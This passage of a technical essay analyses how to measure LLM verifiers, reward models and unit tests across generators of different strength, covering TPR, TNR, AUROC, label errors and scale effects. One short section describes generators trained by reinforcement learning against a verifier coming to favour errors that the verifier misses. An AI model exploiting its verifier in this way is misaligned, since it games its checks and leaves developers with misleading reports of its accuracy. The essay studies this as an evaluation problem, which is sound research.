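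A weaker test doesn't assume bell curves. Suppose a developer randomly accepts three quarters of the weak generator's solutions that the verifier rejected. TNR falls from 0.68 to 0.17, and if TPR was 0.85, it rises to 0.9625. This requires no further ability to tell correct solutions from wrong ones, so if the verifier had a TNR of 0.17 and a TPR below 0.9625 on the strong generator, its discrimination would have declined, provided that its ROC curve on the weak generator is concave. In general, for discrimination not to have declined, the share of correct outputs that the verifier rejects must fall by at least the same proportion as the share of wrong outputs that it rejects.

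The table applies both tests to the fall from 0.68 to 0.17. Every TPR in it is assumed or calculated.

| TPR on the weak generator | d′ | Discrimination has declined if TPR on the strong generator is below | d′ is unchanged if TPR on the strong generator is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.99 | 0.925 | 0.974 |
| 0.80 | 1.31 | 0.950 | 0.988 |
| 0.85 | 1.50 | 0.963 | 0.993 |
| 0.90 | 1.75 | 0.975 | 0.997 |
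| 0.95 | 2.11 | 0.988 | 0.999 |

Zhou and colleagues describe a TPR that is "mostly above 0.7" and approaches 1, which is compatible with a large loss of discrimination or none. If TPR rose from 0.85 to 0.97, d′ would fall from 1.50 to 0.93, and the implied AUROC from 0.86 to 0.74. If TPR rose to 0.993 instead, both would stay the same. Even rates reported to two decimals would often be too coarse to show whether discrimination changed. A TPR reported as 0.99 could be anything from 0.985 to 0.995, which would put d′ anywhere from 1.22 to 1.62.

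Zhou and colleagues' choice of problems also weakens the test. They measured TPR on problems that every generator solved at least once, which excludes the hardest ones, and TNR on problems that every generator failed at least once, which excludes the easiest. The sum of z(TPR) and z(TNR) therefore isn't the distance between any one pair of curves. Changes in the sum between generators are still informative if better-looking solutions shift the verifier's scores by about the same amount on both sets of problems, but nobody has checked whether they do.

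Another of their results shows how misleading TNR can be without TPR. In the strongest tested generator's solutions to reasoning problems, Qwen2.5-7B caught more errors than the much larger GPT-4o, though both caught fewer than half. But GPT-4o had a slightly higher balanced accuracy because it accepted more of the correct solutions.

### Reward models with matched thresholds

Verifiers that give graded scores allow a direct check of whether discrimination changes with the generator. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* tested 19 reward models (models trained to score answers) on answers to MATH-500 problems from the 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1.

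With the same threshold for both generators, the larger model's wrong answers passed more often than the smaller model's for 16 of the 19 reward models. If neither generator had an advantage, a split at least this uneven would occur about once in 225 trials. When each generator had its own threshold, set so that 90% of its correct answers passed, the larger model's wrong answers passed more often for only 9 of the 19, about what chance would give. The paper concludes that the larger model's answers receive higher scores whether right or wrong.

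This is good evidence that a moved threshold can produce the pattern, but weaker evidence that errors don't become subtler. Counting reward models shows the direction of each difference but not its size. Even if the reward models were independent, a count of 9 out of 19 would be compatible with a true share between about 24% and 71%, and they aren't independent, because they all scored the same answers. The comparison also covers only two generators from one family, and the gap between Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-32B in the other study is probably larger.

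The paper also doesn't describe matching answers by problem, so differences in the mix of problems could hide a real decline in discrimination. The larger model's errors presumably come more often from hard problems. If reward models give low scores to most answers to hard problems, they will reject many of those errors without finding the mistake. This would raise TNR on the larger model's answers and could cancel the effect of subtler errors. The mix of problems could hide a decline in pooled AUROC in the same way.

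### Unit tests, which have no threshold to adjust

Programmers check code with unit tests, which run a program on chosen inputs and compare its outputs with the expected ones. A set of unit tests is a simpler verifier than a language model. It accepts a program that passes every test and rejects any other, regardless of how well the program is written.

In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) used the original unit tests of HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short programming tasks, as verifiers. They judged which programs were correct using HumanEval+ and MBPP+, which have many more tests for the same tasks. One HumanEval task asks for a function that returns only the positive numbers in a list. A model wrote a function that also converted them to whole numbers. It passed the original tests because they contained only whole numbers, but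 it failed the extended tests.

Stroebl and colleagues use "false positive rate" to mean the share of passing programs that are wrong (1 minus acceptance precision), and they found that it was higher for weaker models. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* uses the term for the share of wrong programs that pass (the false acceptance rate), which it calculates from their published data. On HumanEval, this rate rose from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a weak model, to 31% for GPT-4o. Its rank correlation with model accuracy was 0.97 across 17 models, and 0.95 across ten models on MBPP. The paper calls this a replication of the earlier finding, although the two rates move in opposite directions as models improve.

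Both findings can be true because weak models write many more wrong programs. Suppose the weak model solves 10% of tasks and the strong one 85%, and each writes 1,000 programs. The tests let through all 100 of the weak model's correct programs and about 14 of its 900 wrong ones, so 12% of its passing programs are wrong. They let through all 850 of the strong model's correct programs and about 47 of its 150 wrong ones, so 5% of its passing programs are wrong. A user who only runs programs that pass is better off with the strong model, even though the tests miss a far larger share of its errors.

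The tests almost never reject a correct program. Stroebl and colleagues excluded the few tasks where the tests did so, which makes TPR exactly 1. When TPR is the same for all generators, a lower TNR means that the tests discriminate less well. With the published false acceptance rates, balanced accuracy falls from 0.99 to about 0.85. A stricter threshold could not reverse this drop, because the wrong programs that the tests accept already pass every test.

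Unit tests are thus the clearest case of a better generator lowering a verifier's discrimination while the verifier stays the same. It is not yet known whether this happens because the better generator's errors are subtler or because they come from different tasks. GPT-4o fails on fewer tasks than Vicuna-7B, and a larger share of those tasks may have poor tests. Stroebl and colleagues found that their result was largely due to poor tests on some tasks, and that the relationship was stronger when they kept only tasks where fewer than 90% of passing programs were correct. Using the published programs to compare false acceptance rates on tasks that both models sometimes fail would separate the two explanations.

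Stroebl and colleagues also found that when they kept sampling programs until one passed, the passing program was more likely to be wrong the more attempts it had taken. Their model of Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval shows how this can happen without any change in discrimination. In the model, 58% of the tasks are easy, with an 87% chance of success per attempt, and 42% are hard, with a 13% chance. The tests accept every correct program and reject 75% of wrong ones on both kinds of task. These figures imply that 16% of the programs that pass on the first attempt are wrong, compared with 42% of those that first pass on the second attempt and 58% on the third. The early attempts solve most of the easy tasks, so the remaining tasks are mostly hard, and the error rate among new attempts is much higher.

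### Generators trained against the verifier

None of these comparisons tested a verifier that had been used to train the generator. Reinforcement learning can reward a generator each time the verifier accepts an output, which favours errors that the verifier misses. TNR could then fall even if the generator's other errors stayed as easy to catch as before.

*Checking the Checkers* cites one case in which a fixed model that scored solution steps became less accurate as the generator trained. It says that tests on a fixed set of outputs may understate how many exploitable errors a verifier accepts during training, but that nobody has measured this directly in reinforcement learning. Neither the error-rate formulas nor a threshold set before training can account for a change in the verifier's accuracy, so a developer would have to label new outputs as training proceeds.

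### A comparison that could decide between the explanations

None of these studies makes the comparison in the last column of the table of explanations while holding both the problems and the TPR fixed. That would require graded scores from one verifier for several generators, on problems where each generator has both correct and wrong solutions. The researcher would then compare TNR at a fixed TPR, or the within-problem AUROC, weighting each problem equally. A fall in either would mean the stronger generator's errors are harder to tell from its correct solutions. If both stayed level while TNR at the old threshold fell, the threshold would be the cause.

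Zhou and colleagues already have most of the data this requires, because each of their generators attempted every problem 64 times. A researcher could run the study's open-weight verifiers several times on each solution and use the share of acceptances as a graded score. With 200 correct and 200 wrong solutions from each generator, the standard error of each AUROC would be about 0.02 if the solutions were independent. That is small enough to distinguish an AUROC of 0.86 from 0.74, but not from 0.83. Experts would also have to check that the solutions labeled wrong are actually wrong.

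To test the effect of polish more directly, researchers could have a language model rewrite a weak generator's correct and wrong solutions in the style of a strong generator, then check that every mistake was still there. If a verifier accepted more of both the correct and the wrong solutions after rewriting, but its AUROC stayed the same, style would have moved its threshold. If rewriting made little difference, subtler mistakes would be the more likely reason for the low TNR on strong generators.

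Current evidence is strong that TPR and TNR change with the generator, but mixed on whether AUROC does. A developer who replaces a generator should therefore measure the verifier again, as *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* also recommends, instead of adjusting the old scores for the new error rate. The main obstacle is finding enough wrong solutions. If a generator solves a problem 99% of the time, 64 attempts will contain 0.64 errors on average.

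## What can be measured when nearly all outputs are right or nearly all are wrong?

The precision of a measured TNR depends only on how many wrong outputs the test contains. Suppose a verifier catches 60% of errors and a researcher tests it on 1,000 outputs. If 500 of them are wrong, the standard error of the TNR is √(0.60 × 0.40/500) = 0.022. If 20 are wrong, the standard error is 0.11, and the 95% confidence interval around a measured TNR of 0.60 runs from about 0.39 to 0.78. If a researcher compared two generators with 20 errors each, a real fall in TNR from 0.60 to 0.40 would be only 1.3 standard errors of the difference.

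AUROC uses the correct outputs as well, but they help less than one might expect. For m wrong and n correct outputs and an AUROC of A, Hanley and McNeil give the standard error as

√((A(1 − A) + (m − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n − 1)(Q₂ − A²))/(mn)).

Q₁ is the probability that two random wrong outputs both score below one random correct output, and Q₂ is the probability that one random wrong output scores below two random correct ones. A common shortcut estimates both from the AUROC, A, alone, as Q₁ = A/(2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A). For an AUROC of 0.85, the shortcut gives a standard error for the AUROC of 0.012 with 500 outputs of each kind and 0.054 with 20 wrong and 980 correct. With 20 wrong outputs and a million correct ones, the standard error would still be 0.054.

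The shortcut assumes a particular shape for the two score distributions and treats them differently. With 20 wrong outputs, swapping the roles of correct and wrong outputs in the formula gives a standard error of 0.030, and the model with two equally wide bell curves gives 0.042. All three standard errors are too large for a moderate change in discrimination, such as a fall from 0.85 to 0.80, to be detected.

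Current models leave even fewer errors on some benchmarks. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the 43 research-level mathematics problems of FrontierMath Tier 4. With one attempt per problem, that leaves about one wrong answer on which to test a verifier. With one wrong answer, the measured TNR can only be 0 or 1. If the verifier catches the error, the exact 95% confidence interval for its TNR runs from 0.025 to 1.

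When a generator is nearly always wrong, the verifier's true negative rate (TNR) can be estimated precisely, but its true positive rate (TPR) can't, because few outputs are correct. With 20 correct outputs, a TPR of 0.90 has a standard error of 0.067.

### How wrong labels distort a verifier's scores

A larger sample reduces random error, but it cannot correct wrong labels. A label can be wrong because the reference answer is wrong, or because the program that compares answers treats equivalent answers as different.

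Suppose a generator writes 10,000 outputs, 200 of them wrong, and 1% of labels are flipped at random. Two wrong outputs are then labeled correct and 98 correct outputs are labeled wrong, so a third of the 296 outputs labeled wrong are actually correct. A verifier with TPR = 0.90 and TNR = 0.60 rejects about 119 of the 198 outputs that are really wrong and 10 of the 98 that are correct, so its measured TNR is 129/296, or 0.43. Even a perfect verifier would have a measured TNR of only 0.67, because it would accept the 98 correct outputs.

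If c is the share of apparent errors that are really correct, then

measured TNR = (1 − c) × TNR + c × (1 − TPR).

The same rate of flipped labels distorts the verifier's measured performance more as real errors become rarer. All figures in the table are calculated, assuming that 1% of labels are flipped and that the verifier never changes.

| Generator accuracy p | Apparent errors that are correct | Measured TNR (true value 0.60) | Measured AUROC (true value 0.85) |
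|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1% | 0.60 | 0.84 |
| 0.90 | 8% | 0.56 | 0.82 |
| 0.98 | 33% | 0.43 | 0.73 |
| 0.99 | 50% | 0.35 | 0.67 |
| 0.995 | 67% | 0.27 | 0.62 |

TNR and AUROC depend on the generator's error rate only when some labels are wrong. In that case, a researcher who assumed that every label was right would conclude that the verifier gets steadily worse as the generator improves.

When most outputs are wrong, label errors lower the measured TPR instead. If 2% of outputs are correct and 1% of labels are flipped, a third of the outputs labeled correct are wrong, and the same verifier has a measured TPR of 0.73 when its true TPR is 0.90.

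The AUROC column uses a result from Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*. They study scores that estimate how uncertain a model is about its answer, which people use to detect wrong answers. If label errors are unrelated to the score, their formula simplifies to

measured AUROC = 0.5 + (AUROC − 0.5) × (a + b − 1),

where a is the share of outputs labelled correct that are correct, and b is the share of outputs labelled wrong that are wrong. Label errors of this kind pull every score toward 0.5 by the same factor, so with enough data they do not change which score ranks first. Santilli and colleagues treat a and b as fixed properties of the labelling method. That works for comparing several scores on one set of outputs. It fails for comparing one score across generators, because b falls as the generator improves.

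Label errors related to the score can change the ranking too. Santilli and colleagues tested eight uncertainty scores with seven labelling methods, on four question-answering data sets and four models. Some labelling methods count the words an answer shares with the reference, which favours short answers. Some uncertainty scores also favour short answers, because the probability of a sequence shrinks with every added word. Answer length alone seemed to be a competitive error detector with word-overlap labels, but it ranked last when the labels came from a language model that compared each answer with the reference.

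Santilli and colleagues then checked the labels against four human annotations for each of 450 answers, using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The language model's kappa with individual annotators was between 0.80 and 0.85, about as high as the annotators' kappa with each other. ROUGE-L, a widely used measure of word overlap, agreed with the annotators no better than chance at its usual threshold of 0.5. They therefore recommend language-model labels, but warn that using the same model to label answers and to score them could inflate the result.

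### How common wrong labels are

Some of the data in current use has a label error rate above 1%. *Checking the Checkers* collects audits from many papers on verifiers used in training. In one audit of 226,000 responses that automatic checkers had rejected, 38.5% were correct, and most of these were written in a different language, format or notation from the reference answer. A rule-based checker on MATH-500 rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. If a researcher used that checker to label answers from a generator that is right 90% of the time, 48% of the answers labeled wrong would be correct.

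References can also be wrong. *Checking the Checkers* reports errors in 11% of the solutions in HumanEval and about 20% of the labels in PRM800K, a set of human judgements about steps in mathematical solutions. In a sample of database-query problems, 62% had annotation errors. These figures cover different kinds of fault, and not every faulty reference leads to a wrong label.

The original MBPP tests accept 15.3% of one base model's programs that the extended tests reject. One of the audits examined programs on which the two test sets disagreed in this way and found that only about half were really wrong. Some of the false acceptances that Stroebl and colleagues counted on MBPP may therefore have been correct programs.

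### Can label errors explain the falling TNR?

The table of flipped labels shows the same pattern that Zhou and colleagues found with real verifiers, whose TNR fell as generators improved. They used only problems that every generator failed at least once, which could also make label errors more common. This rule removes correctly labelled problems that the strongest generator always solves, but it keeps nearly all problems with a wrong reference answer, because a strong generator that keeps giving the true answer is marked wrong each time.

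Suppose 20 of 1,000 problems have a wrong reference, and 300 of the others are hard enough that every generator fails at least once. The mislabelled problems would make up 2% of the full set but 6% of the selected set. Strong generators would mostly answer the mislabelled problems correctly, while weak generators would often get them wrong, so the label errors would lower TNR more for strong generators.

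Label errors alone are unlikely to explain the whole fall in measured TNR from 0.68 to 0.17. If the verifier's true TNR had stayed at 0.68 and it accepted 99% of correct solutions, 76% of the strong generator's apparent errors would have to be correct. If a fifth of them were correct, measured TNR would fall only to 0.55. Zhou and colleagues also rechecked every answer their main program marked wrong, using three other programs and two language models, in case it was equivalent to the reference answer. But all these checks used the same reference answer, so they could not reveal an error in it.

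Zhou and colleagues did not test how much of the fall comes from label errors. They found that strong generators' wrong solutions contain fewer surface-level errors, but label errors could also contribute to this pattern, because correct solutions mislabeled as wrong would contain few such errors too. A simple first check would be to look for problems on which several strong generators agree on an answer that differs from the reference, and have an expert solve them.

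### Verifiers on easy and hard problems

Problem difficulty affects the verifier's accuracy as well as the number of errors the generator makes. Zhou and colleagues defined a problem's difficulty as the share of attempts that solved it, averaged over their fifteen models, and divided the problems into four equal groups by difficulty. TPR rose steadily from the hardest group to the easiest in mathematics, knowledge questions and reasoning. *Checking the Checkers* cites the rates at which verifiers rejected correct solutions, which were 49.0% in the hardest group and 0.6% in the easiest.

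The main reason seems to be that verifiers often solve the problem themselves and compare answers. In one problem, two people have identical bags of five differently coloured balls. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, Bob moves a random ball back, and the question is how likely the bags are to match again. After Alice's move, Bob's bag holds six balls, two of them the colour she moved, so the answer is 2/6, or 1/3. GPT-4o calculated 1/5 and rejected a correct solution. Zhou and colleagues used another language model to look for such mistakes in GPT-4o's explanations and found them in 39.1% of its wrongful rejections on hard problems.

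The true negative rate (TNR) showed no consistent trend with difficulty, except that two reasoning models caught more errors on easier problems. Opposing effects might explain the lack of a trend. On easy problems, most wrong solutions come from weak generators, whose errors verifiers catch more often. But real errors are also rarer on easy problems, so correct solutions mislabeled as wrong would make up more of the apparent errors and lower the measured TNR.

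Across all problems, models that solved more of them were also better verifiers by balanced accuracy. The relationship differed with difficulty:

| Share of attempts that solve the problem | Relationship between solving and verifying |
|---|---|
| 10–30% (hard) | In mathematics, balanced accuracy levels off at about 0.65; in the other subjects it is flat |
| 40–50% (medium) | Nearly a straight line, with a correlation above 0.9 |
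| 80–90% (easy) | A straight line until models solve about 90% of the problems, then a steep rise |

On mathematics problems that 20–30% of attempts solved, Qwen3-32B gave the right answer about 60% of the time and Qwen2.5-72B about 40%, yet both had a balanced accuracy of about 0.7 as verifiers. Zhou and colleagues suggest that a verifier needs to solve problems reliably before further ability helps it judge solutions. On the easiest problems, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B both solved nearly everything, so solving accuracy could not distinguish them, but their balanced accuracies still differed by about 0.1.

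Zhou and colleagues also compared how much GPT-4o and the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B improved a generator's accuracy when used as filters. The two verifiers gave similar gains, of at most about 10 percentage points, on very easy and very hard problems. On easy problems, the gains are similar largely because any verifier's gain shrinks to zero as the generator's accuracy approaches 100%. For example, on problems that the generator solves 95% of the time, a hypothetical strong verifier with TPR = 0.95 and TNR = 0.80 would add 3.9 points, and a weak one with TPR = 0.85 and TNR = 0.50 would add 2.0, even though their values of J are 0.75 and 0.35.

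The same arithmetic explains less about the hard problems. When the generator is right 5% of the time, these two verifiers would add 15 and 3 points, so similar gains at that level suggest that the stronger verifier has lost most of its advantage. The balanced accuracies support this, because the gap between GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-7B was smallest on the hardest problems. Equal gains therefore let a developer draw a conclusion about the verifiers when nearly all outputs are wrong, but hardly when nearly all are right.

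### Balanced accuracy below chance

On hard reasoning problems, some verifiers did worse than chance, with a balanced accuracy below 0.5. Zhou and colleagues explain that these verifiers tend to solve the problem themselves and accept only answers that match their own. Suppose a question has three options and the verifier always picks a wrong one. It then rejects every correct answer, so its TPR is 0. When the generator is also wrong, and both models choose at random between the two wrong options, their answers match half the time. The verifier therefore rejects only half of the wrong answers, which gives a TNR of 0.5 and a balanced accuracy of 0.25.

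The calculation extends to a question with k options and a verifier that solves it with probability s. If wrong choices are random,

TPR = s and TNR = s + (1 − s) × (k − 2)/(k − 1).

Balanced accuracy is then below 0.5 exactly when s is below 1/k, that is, when the verifier would solve the problem less often than a random guesser. For a verifier that is always wrong, balanced accuracy is 0.25 with three options, 0.33 with four and 0.44 with ten. On open-ended problems, two wrong answers seldom match, so TNR is close to 1 and balanced accuracy hardly falls below 0.5. This fits the results, where no scores fell below chance in mathematics or on the ten-option knowledge questions.

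Models can do worse than guessing because of how researchers select the problems. Zhou and colleagues found this effect on problems that fewer than 30% of attempts solved. Random guessing on a three-option question succeeds 33% of the time, so this selection keeps questions that lead models to the same mistake. In one, the model must decide whether a text stating that platypuses are mammals implies that they are reptiles. The reference answer is "Uncertain", because the text doesn't rule out that a mammal can be a reptile. Only 12% of attempts gave that answer. Qwen2.5-72B rejected a solution with the reference answer on the grounds that the answer should be "No".

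If the generator and the verifier share a misconception, their wrong answers match more often than by chance, and TNR falls further. If they match 80% of the time, a verifier whose own answers are always wrong has a balanced accuracy of 0.10. A wrong reference answer would look the same, because most models would agree on an answer that counts as wrong. Reversing the verdicts would raise the score on these problems, but a user can't identify those problems without the reference answers.

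### When the choice of scale decides whether a gap narrows

Suppose one generator improves from 50% to 75% accuracy and another from 95% to 97.5%. The first gains 25 percentage points and the second 2.5, but both make half as many errors as before. In log-odds, the first gains 1.10 and the second 0.72. Accuracy compresses differences near 0% and 100%, and there is no single way to correct for this.

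Psychologists know this problem from experiments that measure the probability of a correct response. An interaction occurs when the effect of one factor depends on another, as when a strong verifier's advantage over a weak one depends on the generator. Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, argues that probabilities matter only for what they reveal about an underlying quantity, such as memory strength. Researchers therefore have to specify how the probability depends on that quantity before they interpret an interaction. Rohrer and Arslan, in *Precise Answers to Vague Questions*, call an interaction removable if it appears or disappears with the choice of scale, and include floor and ceiling effects among the causes.

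For example, Zhou and colleagues describe filtering with GPT-4o as closing 75.7% of the accuracy gap between the two Gemma generators. The table continues the earlier invented case in which the two models start at 60.0% and 70.3% accuracy and the verifier has the same TPR and TNR on both.

| | Weaker model | Stronger model | Difference in accuracy | Ratio of odds | Ratio of error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
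| Before filtering | 60.0% | 70.3% | 10.3 points | 1.58 | 1.35 |
| After filtering | 92.8% | 95.3% | 2.5 points | 1.58 | 1.54 |

Filtering shrinks the accuracy gap between the weaker and stronger models by three quarters. The ratio of their odds of being correct stays the same, because acceptance multiplies both models' odds by the same factor. The relative gap in errors widens, since the weaker model makes 35% more errors than the stronger one before filtering and 54% more afterwards. The difference in percentage points is the relevant measure for a user who pays a fixed price for each wrong answer, but its narrowing does not show that verification helps weak generators more in any other sense.

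The steep rise on easy problems may be a similar effect. An increase in solving accuracy from 90% to 99% is only nine points, but it removes nine tenths of the errors and is as large in log-odds as an increase from 50% to slightly above 90%. A relationship that is linear in log-odds could therefore look like a sudden jump. Compression cannot so easily explain the plateau on hard problems, because the solving accuracies there, 40% and 60%, are in the middle of the scale.

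A verifier's own scores have the same problem. Under the two-bell-curve model, a verifier with d′ = 3 and another with d′ = 2 have balanced accuracies of 0.93 and 0.84 if each threshold is halfway between the curves. If a stronger generator lowers both values of d′ by 1, the balanced accuracies fall to 0.84 and 0.69. The gap between the verifiers widens from 9 to 15 points in balanced accuracy but remains 1 in d′. Which measure describes the gap better depends on whether the two-bell-curve model is right.

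A reversal, such as Qwen2.5-7B overtaking GPT-4o in TNR on the strongest generator's solutions, will appear on any scale that keeps higher values above lower ones. A difference in thresholds could still be the cause.

### Remedies and their costs

The most direct remedy for too few errors is to generate more outputs. Estimating a TNR of 0.60 with a standard error of 0.03 requires about 270 errors, and a generator that is right 98% of the time has to write about 13,300 outputs to produce that many. Labeling them all is practical when a program can do it, but seldom when experts have to.

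Errors from new problems add more information about a verifier than errors from repeated attempts at the few problems that the generator sometimes fails. A verifier that misses an error once will often miss the next one on the same problem. *Checking the Checkers* cites a correlation of 0.53 between an answer checker's failures on eight attempts at one problem. If a verifier's mistakes were equally correlated, eight wrong solutions to one problem would carry as much information as 8/(1 + 7 × 0.53) = 1.7 independent ones, and even an unlimited number would carry only as much as 1.9.

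Oversampling can also change the mix of errors. Suppose a generator attempts each of two problems 64 times, failing 60 times on the first and 4 times on the second, and the verifier catches 40% of the errors on the first problem and 80% on the second. The verifier's TNR is 0.425 on all 64 errors, but 0.60 if the researcher takes four errors from each problem. The first figure describes the errors a user would meet, while the second weights the problems equally, which suits a comparison between generators.

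Problems of medium difficulty yield both correct and wrong solutions in few attempts. If the generator solves a problem half the time, 64 attempts give about 32 of each. However, a verifier's performance on these problems does not carry over to the rest. In the results by difficulty, TPR is higher on easier problems, and a more capable verifier helps most clearly in the middle range, so a test there could exaggerate how much a better verifier would help elsewhere.

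A comparison across generators still has to use the same problems for each, but a problem that is moderately hard for a weak generator may be trivial for a strong one. The problems that are moderately hard for both may be few and unusual.

Strong generators make plenty of natural errors on harder problem sets, but these problems take more work to write and their reference answers are harder to check. Verifiers may also be unable to solve the problems, which lowers their balanced accuracy to its plateau or, with few answer options, below chance. The supply of errors is also temporary, as the 97.6% score on FrontierMath Tier 4 illustrates.

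Auditing the labels is most efficient when errors are rare. In the example with 10,000 outputs and 1% flipped labels, experts who rechecked only the 296 apparent errors would find all 98 correct answers mislabeled as errors. They would miss two real errors among the 9,704 outputs marked correct. With a generator that is right half the time, they would have to recheck 5,000 apparent errors to find 50 wrong labels, which hardly affect the result. Each check can take a lot of work, though, since a strong generator's remaining errors tend to be on difficult problems.

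Experts could save work by rechecking only the apparent errors that the verifier accepted, about 167 of the 296. This would find most of the wrong labels, but the ten correct answers that the verifier rejected would still count as caught errors, so the measured TNR would be 0.62 instead of 0.60. The bias is small here and grows with the share of correct outputs that the verifier rejects.

Confidence intervals take little work to compute and prevent the worst overstatements. A verifier that catches all 20 errors in a test has a measured TNR of 1, but it could still miss up to 14% of errors at the one-sided 95% limit. When a test includes several attempts at the same problem, the interval should account for this, for example by resampling whole problems instead of single outputs. Intervals cover only random error. In the flipped-label example, which has 296 apparent errors, the 95% interval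 for TNR runs from about 0.38 to 0.49 and excludes the true value of 0.60. Collecting more outputs with the same faulty labels would only narrow the interval around the wrong value.
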